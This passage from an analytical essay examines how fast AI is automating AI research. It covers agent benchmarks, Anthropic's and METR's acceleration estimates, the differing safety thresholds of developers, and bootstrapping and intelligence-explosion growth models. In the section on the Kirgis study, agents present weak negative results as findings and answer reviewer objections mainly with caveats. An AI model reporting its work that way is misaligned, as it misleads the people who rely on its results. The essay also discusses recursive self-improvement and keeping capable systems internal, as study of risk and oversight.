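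Results are weaker when the work is closer to making a useful model. In PostTrainBench, an AI agent refines a small open-weight model to improve its score on a given benchmark. Clark reports that the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent in spring 2026, while the versions refined by the developers' own staff scored 51 per cent. Even ordinary coding benchmarks can overstate a model's ability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports in its *Notes* that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests on one popular benchmark.

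Developers also publish estimates of how much of their own research AI now does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research work, up from under 1 per cent in February. This figure is for August and refers to work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders also can't tell from the total which components have advanced. Anthropic could reach 26 per cent by handing whole engineering projects to Claude while its staff kept choosing the research questions.

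OpenAI claimed in the same month to have built its "automated research intern", a goal it had set itself for September. By its definition, the intern can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still direct the work and set priorities. The definition therefore leaves out much of research judgment. Help Net Security reported that, in OpenAI's measurements, people had to intervene in over half of the *successful* tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

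The most direct independent evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on the questions of two unpublished papers. In this method, called shadow evaluation, the agents can't look up the answers, and the graders have spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer review is much less reliable. When a leading AI conference had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated.

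Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, the best performer in their trial runs. The model did all the engineering, but the two rejected papers got overall grades of only 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed even though they proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality. They rejected their ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the papers.

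So there is a gap within judgment between proposing a sensible question and knowing what would count as an answer. As a further sign of this, Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. Current models apparently find it easier to pick the better of two ideas than to run a week-long investigation of one.

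Two weaknesses of the test are that the sample was small and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures, so the first setup is less likely to have caused them. They plan further tests with newer models. For now, the results are good evidence of a large gap between engineering and judgment in mid-2026, but poor evidence about whether the gap is growing or shrinking, since nobody ran the same test on earlier models.

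### The slowest component

A gap like this limits how much faster research can go. Suppose coding takes 60 per cent of the time on a project, experiments take 25 per cent and judgment takes 15 per cent. AI then makes coding 12 times faster and experiments 3 times faster, while people continue to supply the judgment at their old pace. If the original project took one unit of time, the new one takes

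0.60/12 + 0.25/3 + 0.15 = 0.05 + 0.083 + 0.15 = 0.283

The project runs about 3.5 times faster (1/0.283). Judgment takes more than half of the remaining time. Even if coding and experiments became instantaneous, the project would still take 0.15 units, so it could run at most about 6.7 times faster.

Further progress in coding would therefore add little to the overall speedup. If coding became 120 times faster instead of 12, the speedup would rise only from 3.5 to 4.2. Doubling the speed of judgment, with coding still 12 times faster, would raise it to 4.8.

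Something similar seems to be happening at Anthropic, which reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive. That is a big change, but much smaller than the increase in code. Kwa's estimate depends on Anthropic's self-reported figure and on his assumptions.

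The calculation above is also too rigid because it assumes that the company keeps doing the same kinds of projects in the same proportions. When code takes less work to produce, researchers can choose projects that need more code and less deliberation, or test three versions of an idea instead of arguing about which to build. The value of their work could then rise by more than calculated.

### When cheap trials can replace judgment

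The best reply to the evidence of uneven progress extends that objection. A system may make up for weak judgment by running many trials.

Whether this works depends on the cost of a trial. Suppose that careful judgment costs *j* per idea, that each trial costs *c*, and that carefully chosen ideas succeed *R* times as often as carelessly chosen ones. For each success, the careless approach needs *R* times as many trials but saves the cost of judgment. It is cheaper when *R* × *c* is less than *c* + *j*, or equivalently when

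*c* < *j* / (*R* − 1)

If an hour or two of discussion among expensive researchers costs $2,000 per idea and makes success five times as likely, testing ideas without the discussion costs less per success as long as each trial costs less than $500. If the researchers' judgment makes success a hundred times as likely, skipping the discussion saves money only when a trial costs less than about $20.

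The balance is different for a large training run. When a run costs $1 million, spending $2,000 on judgment pays for itself even if it makes success only 1 per cent more likely. Cheap trials therefore help least with the runs that determine what goes into a frontier model. If a company's machines are already full, each extra trial also displaces another experiment, however much the company is willing to pay. Chan and colleagues list such computing bottlenecks among the things that could dampen acceleration.

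A system with poor judgment may misread its results, and it may also run fewer trials than its budget allows. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, more money would not have helped the agents, because both finished with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use the remainder.

Trials that use few resources can therefore narrow the gap, mostly in work with small experiments and automatic scoring, where AI agents already do best.

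### What kind of unity is left

These capabilities could belong together because they have a shared cause, because developers want them for the same purpose, or because they emerge at the same time. The evidence is much stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores, with a large general factor in both. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they improve many at once because customers want models that can do many things.

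Epoch AI's analysis slightly favours the contingent world. The first component explained about half of the variation, and a second, barely significant component mostly distinguished Claude models from the rest. Models that scored high on the second component were good at acting as agents and relatively bad at vision and advanced maths. This matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents and suggests that training for one skill doesn't automatically raise the others to the same standard. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments also fits the contingent world, although it would fit the deep world too if that training carried over to other tasks.

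In the deep world, research judgment would keep improving as a by-product of whatever makes models better at coding. In the contingent world, it would improve only once developers found a way to train for it, which is hard because good feedback on research ideas is scarce and slow. Some shared cause probably exists, since much of the general factor remains after adjusting for release date, but its strength is unknown for abilities the benchmarks don't measure.

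The evidence for a shared purpose is much better. OpenAI and Anthropic are openly working to automate AI research, and Clark mentions a start-up that has raised $500 million to do the same. A developer that wants the whole set of capabilities will spend more on whichever ones lag, because once coding is fast, improving the slowest component helps most, as the comparison between doubling the speed of judgment and multiplying the speed of coding by ten showed. Even so, the lagging capabilities may arrive much later than the others, or not at all.

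Treating these capabilities as a single set requires them to arrive simultaneously, and the evidence is mostly against that. In 2024, Owen's interviewees expected AI to take over implementation first. Two years and several generations of models later, agents can do the engineering for a research paper but still can't produce a paper that graders would accept. The gap could close quickly if judgment turns out to be trainable, and a single new model could change this assessment. Until then, fast progress in coding is a reasonable sign that the other components are improving too, but a poor guide to when they will be good enough to work without human researchers.

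## Three ways to say that the threshold has been reached

Because the components of AI research are advancing unevenly, a developer has to choose a test for whether its models have crossed a threshold, rather than wait for all the components to arrive together. It can ask whether an AI system can do researchers' tasks, whether the system can replace the researchers, or whether AI progress has sped up. In public arguments, people often treat these as one question, although the answers can differ.

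The task test is the easiest to run. Testers give the system research tasks, such as making a training program run faster, and score the results, which they can do before anyone uses the system for real work. But they need tasks they can score, and a good model may soon get nearly all of them right. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment of its own models because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate. Once a test is saturated, testers know that a model has passed but not how much harder a task it could do.

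The replacement test is about what would happen if the researchers left. No company is likely to remove its researchers to run the test, so developers estimate how much of the work AI already does. Anthropic uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4 the model "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, over 90 per cent of the company's AI research work involved AI at least as a collaborator by August 2026, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Even if all the work reached AL4, it would not pass a strict replacement test, because people would still be overseeing it.

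Under the pace test, the threshold is reached when progress has sped up by a stated factor, such as two. This test measures what many people fear most, but it needs a measure of progress, a baseline period and a way to tell what caused the change. It also detects the threshold late, because progress has to speed up before anyone can measure the change.

Suppose a company hands all its research to AI systems that work at the same speed as its staff and cost as much as their salaries. It has fully automated its research, but its acceleration is 1, meaning that progress is no faster than before. A second company keeps its researchers and gives them excellent coding agents, which doubles its pace of progress. It passes the pace test but fails the replacement test. A third company doubles its pace by hiring hundreds of good people, with no contribution from AI, and it also passes the pace test.

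### What the developers have promised to watch for

Four developers have published thresholds for AI research. The OpenAI entries below come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the Google DeepMind entries from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, and the Amazon entry from its Frontier Model Safety Framework of February 2025. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026.

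| Developer and threshold | What has to be true | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the rewrite | AI can fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company | Replacement |
| Anthropic, after the rewrite | Two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, fit into one year | Pace |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024 | Task |
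| OpenAI, Critical | A research agent is better than human scientists, or a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Replacement or pace |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than its historical rate | Pace |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost | Replacement |
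| Amazon | AI can replace human researchers and fully automate the making of frontier models that would pose severe risks | Replacement |

None of these thresholds depends only on how well a model does tasks. OpenAI's High level comes closest, because the company could give a model the jobs it would give a mid-career engineer and see how it does. But the level is worded in terms of how much the assistant helps, which also depends on how much of a researcher's day an engineer could take over.

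Anthropic's entry-level researcher is easy to picture, but it is hard to test whether a model matches one. A new employee does small, well-defined jobs and also learns, asks questions and becomes a senior researcher in a few years. A model could do the jobs without doing any of the rest. What counts as entry-level work also changes once the company stops giving people the tasks that AI can do.

The older policy already included the pace test as a separate threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic quantified. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra computers, grew about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. Two years of growth at that rate in a single year would be a 35 × 35, or very roughly thousandfold, increase.

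OpenAI's Critical level combines a leading indicator with a lagging one. The leading indicator is a superhuman research agent, which evaluators could in principle recognise before it has changed the pace of AI progress. The lagging indicator is met only after months of progress at five times the old speed, by which time the company would have built several generations of models. Google DeepMind's acceleration level is likewise met only after the acceleration has happened.

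Google DeepMind's automation level also includes a cost condition, so a system that did the work of a Google team for ten times the money would not reach it. The same system might reach Amazon's level, which has no such condition.

### An outside measurement at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to apply the pace test to a leading developer. METR published it on 5 November, after its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

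Passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* list what Anthropic shared with METR: benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of improvements in training methods, computing power by type of training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about fifteen interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not try the unreleased models itself or ask to. METR was therefore auditing Anthropic's records, and an error in how Anthropic tested its models could have carried over into METR's estimate.

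In return for the access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR kept the right to disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that information. Its findings did depend on redacted information. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project still concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

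### How benchmark scores become a factor of 1.9

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, scores would rise as much in one year as they previously did in nearly two.

Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on METR's assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

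The technical documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model put acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to METR's use of newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and which finished training between July and October 2026. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, to place released and unreleased models on one timeline.

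These extra models help distinguish a lasting acceleration from a one-time jump. If an index that normally rises 10 points a year also makes a single 9-point jump, it rises 19 points that year and progress appears to have accelerated by a factor of 1.9, but the next year it rises only 10 points again. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, written before METR's assessment, raised this possibility about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have built a larger model with more computing power than the trend would predict, or tuned it more closely to its internal benchmarks. In the first case, progress could fall back towards its old pace once computing power returned to trend.

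Later models kept improving, which is evidence against a single jump. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was one big step at Mythos, but thinks the internal models rule this out. Three models from one company are too few to rule it out, but they do make a lasting change more likely.

METR was also confident that Anthropic had not sped up by scaling its training computing power faster than before. This answers the simplest version of the computing-power objection, because if computing power kept growing at the same rate, it can't by itself explain why progress got faster. The objection about tuning to benchmarks is harder to dismiss. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations, which are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less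 tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier figures were too low, they account for some of the apparent acceleration.

Whichever figure is right, METR itself warned that the index could overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae. The index covers tasks with checkable answers, where agents were already strongest, so a doubling on the index could occur alongside slower gains in research judgment.

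### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A company can get faster for many reasons. One researcher METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. METR subjectively estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026.

To combine the two figures, take only the *increase* in pace, since an acceleration of 1 means no change:

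acceleration due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

So AI would account for an acceleration of about 1.7, and the remaining 0.18 would come from new staff and everything else. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of METR's interval and about 2.4 at the top. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, total acceleration would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace.

Even 1.7 is probably a little too high for the whole year. The 80 per cent is for October 2026, while the 1.9 is a rate over the period since October 2025. METR thought that causes other than AI had played a large part at the start of that period. If AI's share averaged 60 per cent over the year, its contribution would be 1 + 0.6 × 0.9, or about 1.5.

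How much faster the company works than it would *without* AI is a different question. If AI accounts for exactly 80 per cent of the increase, removing its part leaves a pace of 1.18, and 1.9 / 1.18 is about 1.6. But researchers were already using some AI in 2024 and 2025, so a company with no AI at all would be slower than 1.18, and the true ratio is higher than 1.6 by an unknown amount. A developer that reports "less than twice as fast" needs to specify whether it means faster than last year or faster than without AI.

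The choice of baseline years can change the verdict by itself. If the current pace is 19 points a year, acceleration is 1.9 against an old pace of 10 points, 2.1 against 9, and 1.6 against 12, even though the company's present work is the same in each case. The baseline matters here because METR suspects that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as matching the past year's benchmark progress with the two years from October 2023, a window that starts five months before the one in its main conclusion.

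Anthropic's policy compares the present with yet another period, 2018 to 2024. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its own models can't show how fast AI progressed in the first half of that period. Anyone applying the policy has to include other companies' models or assume that Anthropic's recent rate of progress is a fair substitute for the industry's earlier rate.

### Why a twelvefold speedup at the desk is not a twelvefold pace

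Anthropic's employees gave much larger numbers. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave the polls very little weight, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

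Even an accurate answer would describe staff productivity, not the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats such claims as labour multipliers, like the one that defines a "3x AI", and says it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models gave a fourfold multiplier at the time.

The rough formula in *A breakdown of AI capability levels*, which turned a tripling of research labour into an overall pace of 1.6, gives a sense of the scale:

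12 times the labour: 2/5 × (11 × 0.75 + 1) + 3/5 = 4.3
4 times the labour: 2/5 × (3 × 0.75 + 1) + 3/5 = 1.9
2 times the labour: 2/5 × (1 × 0.75 + 1) + 3/5 = 1.3

With these rough inputs, the staff's twelvefold estimate would imply more than twice the pace METR found. METR's central figure would require the fourfold multiplier doubted in the Redwood essay for an earlier model. The twofold line is close to the estimate that Kwa (2026) drew from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with him. Anthropic cautions in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

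One interview suggests that a moderate speedup could come from running more experiments. Researchers used to skip some because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI help they now try far more of them. The extra trials partly make up for scarce judgment, and AI doesn't have to replace anyone for this to happen.

METR's findings on replacement were much weaker than those on pace. Staff said that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarised METR as concluding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In October 2026, Anthropic therefore resembled the company with excellent coding agents, in that it was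 close to passing a pace test set at two but well short of full automation.

### METR's two reviews and the argument over them

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. A company that watches only for the replacement of researchers will miss this kind of acceleration, which METR later described.

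The evidence in the February report was also thin. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR would probably have disagreed with the report on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed that the risk was very low for its own reasons, such as the results of its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

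Anthropic's next risk report, in August, did address acceleration. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

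A reader of the public version would reasonably have assumed a figure of about 1.5. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The public sentence was true if the central estimate was right. But because the threshold is two, an outsider mostly wants to know whether the figure is closer to 1.5 or 1.97.

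In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both judgements can be true because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't directly show how dangerous a model is.

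Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. In remarks quoted by thezvi, she concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Whether she is right depends on which acceleration counts and which baseline is used, and the data can't determine either choice. If all acceleration counts, whatever its cause, the estimate of 1.9 is effectively two, given the width of the interval. If only AI's contribution counts, the estimate of 1.7 falls short, though the interval still includes two. A baseline of 2018 to 2024 could move either answer in either direction. The evidence supports "plausibly crossed" better than a definite yes or no.

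McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy.

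His argument has some merit, because a method that doubles one company's pace could double another's. But the company that benefits commercially from secrecy also decided what to keep secret, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. One reader, thezvi, infers from the gaps that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together, which gives little support to that inference.

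METR's result surprised some of the people best placed to predict it, which counts in its favour. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Evaluators who publish a number well above their own expectations are less likely to have been biased toward finding it.

Future assessments may be easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a separate arrangement, announced on 15 October 2026, that gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish assessments without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design. The redacted details could still include some of what a reader would need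 to check an estimate of acceleration.

### Could every developer use the same threshold?

The existing thresholds are most similar at the highest levels of capability. OpenAI's Critical level, Google DeepMind's automation level and Amazon's threshold all describe something close to full automation, and the companies could probably agree on one wording. But a shared threshold at that level would not apply to a company whose pace of progress had doubled while its researchers still directed the work.

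Below full automation, the two companies' thresholds for pace are far apart. Anthropic's test is set at twice the old speed, while the pace indicator in OpenAI's Critical level is five times the speed of 2024. A developer whose progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.9 would be just short of Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's. OpenAI's High level might apply to that developer earlier, but it measures help to individual researchers, which can't be converted exactly into a measure of pace.

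Each company also uses its own research as the baseline. OpenAI compares against its researchers in 2024, and Google DeepMind compares against teams at Google. Suppose that two developers use the same AI system, and one of them had a bad year in 2024 because of a failed training run. That developer's acceleration will look larger, even though its models may be worse. A common pace test would need one index that covers every developer, one set of baseline years, and a rule about whether hiring and extra computers count. It would also have to include unreleased models, since METR's estimate for Anthropic rose when METR added them.

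A replacement test avoids the baseline problem, but the parties would have to agree on which job the system must be able to do. It could be the job of an entry-level researcher, the work of any team at Google, or the whole process of making a frontier model. These are very different amounts of work, and a system could manage the smallest years before the largest. The parties would also have to agree on a budget.

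Measurements would be easier to standardise than the threshold. Each developer could publish its task scores, the share of research that AI does at each level of autonomy, and its pace against a common baseline, and outsiders could then apply their own thresholds. Business Today reports that Anthropic wants other companies to publish similar measurements, but acknowledges that there is no standard method and that relying on AI systems to rate work done by AI is risky. However, shared measurements would not oblige anyone to act, as a threshold is meant to.

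Researchers in the field are divided in much the same way. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They split over whether regulators should set red lines, but almost all favoured transparency-based measures. The sample is small, and opinions may have changed since the interviews, which took place before the acceleration that METR measured.

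Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use. If they are right, a common threshold that applies only at a model's release would come too late, because the model would already have spent months helping to build the next one.

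## Whether AI research capability leads to every other dangerous capability

An AI system that was good only at AI research could not shut down a power grid or talk a crowd into a riot. According to the bootstrapping argument, it would still be dangerous because it could build another system that could do these things. This argument is the main support for centrality.

### Good, Bostrom and the direction of the argument

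The usual starting point is a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

Good started with a machine that was already better than people at every intellectual activity, and concluded that it would also be better at designing machines. The bootstrapping argument has to go the other way, from skill at AI research to general ability. That is harder to show, because the system may start out useless at everything else.

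Nick Bostrom took this step in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six abilities that would matter strategically at a far superhuman level: amplifying intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system that excelled at amplifying intelligence could make itself smarter and then acquire any of the other five it lacked. Bostrom added that there are other routes, since a system that was brilliant at strategy might devise a plan for becoming more intelligent. If he is right, AI research is only one of several routes, so his argument supports the claim that AI research capability is sufficient for the other capabilities much better than the claim that it is necessary.

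*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) applies the idea to today's AI companies, where each generation of systems would help design the next. Automated AI research most directly improves the ability to do AI research, so the process amplifies itself.

### What has to be true

To get from an artificial AI researcher to, say, an artificial weapons designer, the argument needs four premises:

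1. A system with the AI research set can improve AI without scarce human experts.
2. The feedback from better AI to better AI research is strong enough to go far.
3. The gains reach the domains where AI could do catastrophic harm.
4. No missing input, such as data or materials, holds those domains back for long.

A system with the full set of AI research capabilities can improve AI without human experts almost by definition, since a system that still needs them doesn't have the set. It is unclear whether any system will have it soon. Some evidence suggests that AI has better research judgment than the rejected papers in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues indicate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an Anthropic comparison of Claude with human researchers at making AI research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 beat the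 humans 50 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. But making single decisions is easier than running a week-long investigation, and Anthropic was assessing its own product.

An AI system may also need human experts to produce training data. Training a successor to be good at chemistry, for example, may require problems and corrections from chemists. A system could therefore stop needing AI researchers long before it stops needing experts in other fields, which matters for the last premise.

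### How fast each doubling follows the last

Whether Good's "unquestionably" is justified depends on how quickly ideas run out. If every improvement in software makes the next one much harder to find, a fully automated research effort could slow down year after year, even though each generation of AI researchers is better than the last.

Economists study this with a growth model that Charles Jones developed for innovation in general. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of capability. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, *A* rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, because developers needed only one seven-hundredth of the training to match GPT-2, an early language model. The growth rate of *A* then depends on two things:

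growth rate of *A* = (research effort)^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

The number *λ* (lambda) is the return to research effort. If *λ* is 0.5, four times the effort gives twice the progress. The number *β* (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, the same effort gives half the growth rate once *A* has quadrupled.

When people do the research, effort grows only as fast as the company can hire. When AI does all of it, better software also means more or better researchers on the same machines. In the simplest case, effort grows in proportion to *A*, so *A* can replace it in the formula:

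growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Whether each doubling of *A* takes more or less time than the last depends on the sign of *λ* − *β*. If the difference is +0.2, each doubling takes about 87 per cent as long as the last, because 2^(−0.2) is about 0.87. If it is −0.2, each takes about 115 per cent as long. The last two columns below give the total time for larger gains, as a multiple of the time the first doubling takes.

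| *λ* − *β* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 32-fold gain | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 87% as long | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 0 | the same | 5 | 10 |
| −0.2 | 115% as long | 6.7 | 20 |

If the difference is positive, the doubling times shrink so quickly that *A* becomes infinite after about 7.7 times the length of the first doubling. No real software will do that, so the model must break down at some point, which it can't predict.

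The table also shows that the sign matters less at first than one might expect from the arguments about it. If automation made the first doubling take two months, a 32-fold gain would take about eight months with a difference of +0.2 and about thirteen with −0.2, both of which are extremely fast. The sign matters more for how far the process goes. A thousandfold gain would take about a year with +0.2 and more than three years with −0.2.

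Lermen uses an even simpler model, in which research capability *C* grows at a rate proportional to itself:

d*C*/d*t* = *k* × *C*

This gives ordinary exponential growth, as in the middle row of the table. Lermen anticipates the objection that AI progress is already exponential. He cites estimates that the computing power available to AI companies doubles about every 7 months, and that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every 8 months. Together, these trends double "effective compute" every 3.7 months. He answers that human researchers don't get smarter or faster as this happens, but automated ones would.

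That difference is real, but an exponential curve alone doesn't make future progress faster than today's. If computing power stopped growing, the rate of software progress would have to more than double to match today's combined rate. Lermen's model therefore supports an alarming conclusion only if automation raises *k* a lot or doubling times shrink. He also says the model assumes that automated research can overcome bottlenecks such as slow experiments, finite data, limited hardware and diminishing returns, which is what's in dispute.

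### Estimates of the return to research

Nobody can observe *λ* and *β* directly, and they are hard to estimate separately. Their ratio is easier. When *A* grows at a steady rate, the extra research effort each year must exactly offset the growing difficulty of ideas, so

*λ* / *β* = (growth rate of *A*) / (growth rate of research effort)

A ratio above 1 means the same as a positive difference. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, which puts the ratio at about 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. Estimates of the ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models give ranges that lie on both sides of 1.

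The central value depends heavily on which estimates are used. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list include 2.5-fold a year for pre-training at the largest scale and tenfold a year for all methods together. If research effort triples each year, the ratio is 0.83 with the first estimate and 2.1 with the second. Research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so its effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If progress hasn't sped up to match, the ratio is lower than the one calculated from older data.

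Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, read the historical evidence more favourably and conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The data hardly support a stronger conclusion. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more researchers. But what those industries produce, such as better wheat, doesn't do the research itself, so their history is evidence that ideas get harder to find, but not that automated research would fail to keep up.

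### Would computing power run out first?

Even excellent researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't feed directly into a product.

Suppose AI gives a company 100 times as much research labour but no new machines. If labour and computing power matter equally and can partly replace each other, research output rises tenfold, the square root of 100. But if testing each idea takes a fixed amount of computing and the machines are already fully used, the company can't test more ideas. It gains only to the extent that its new workers choose better experiments or reduce the computing each one needs.

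Eth and Davidson consider two such obstacles: training a model from scratch takes months, and many experiments are expensive. They think there are ways around both. In particular, better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so the loop might reduce these obstacles as it continues.

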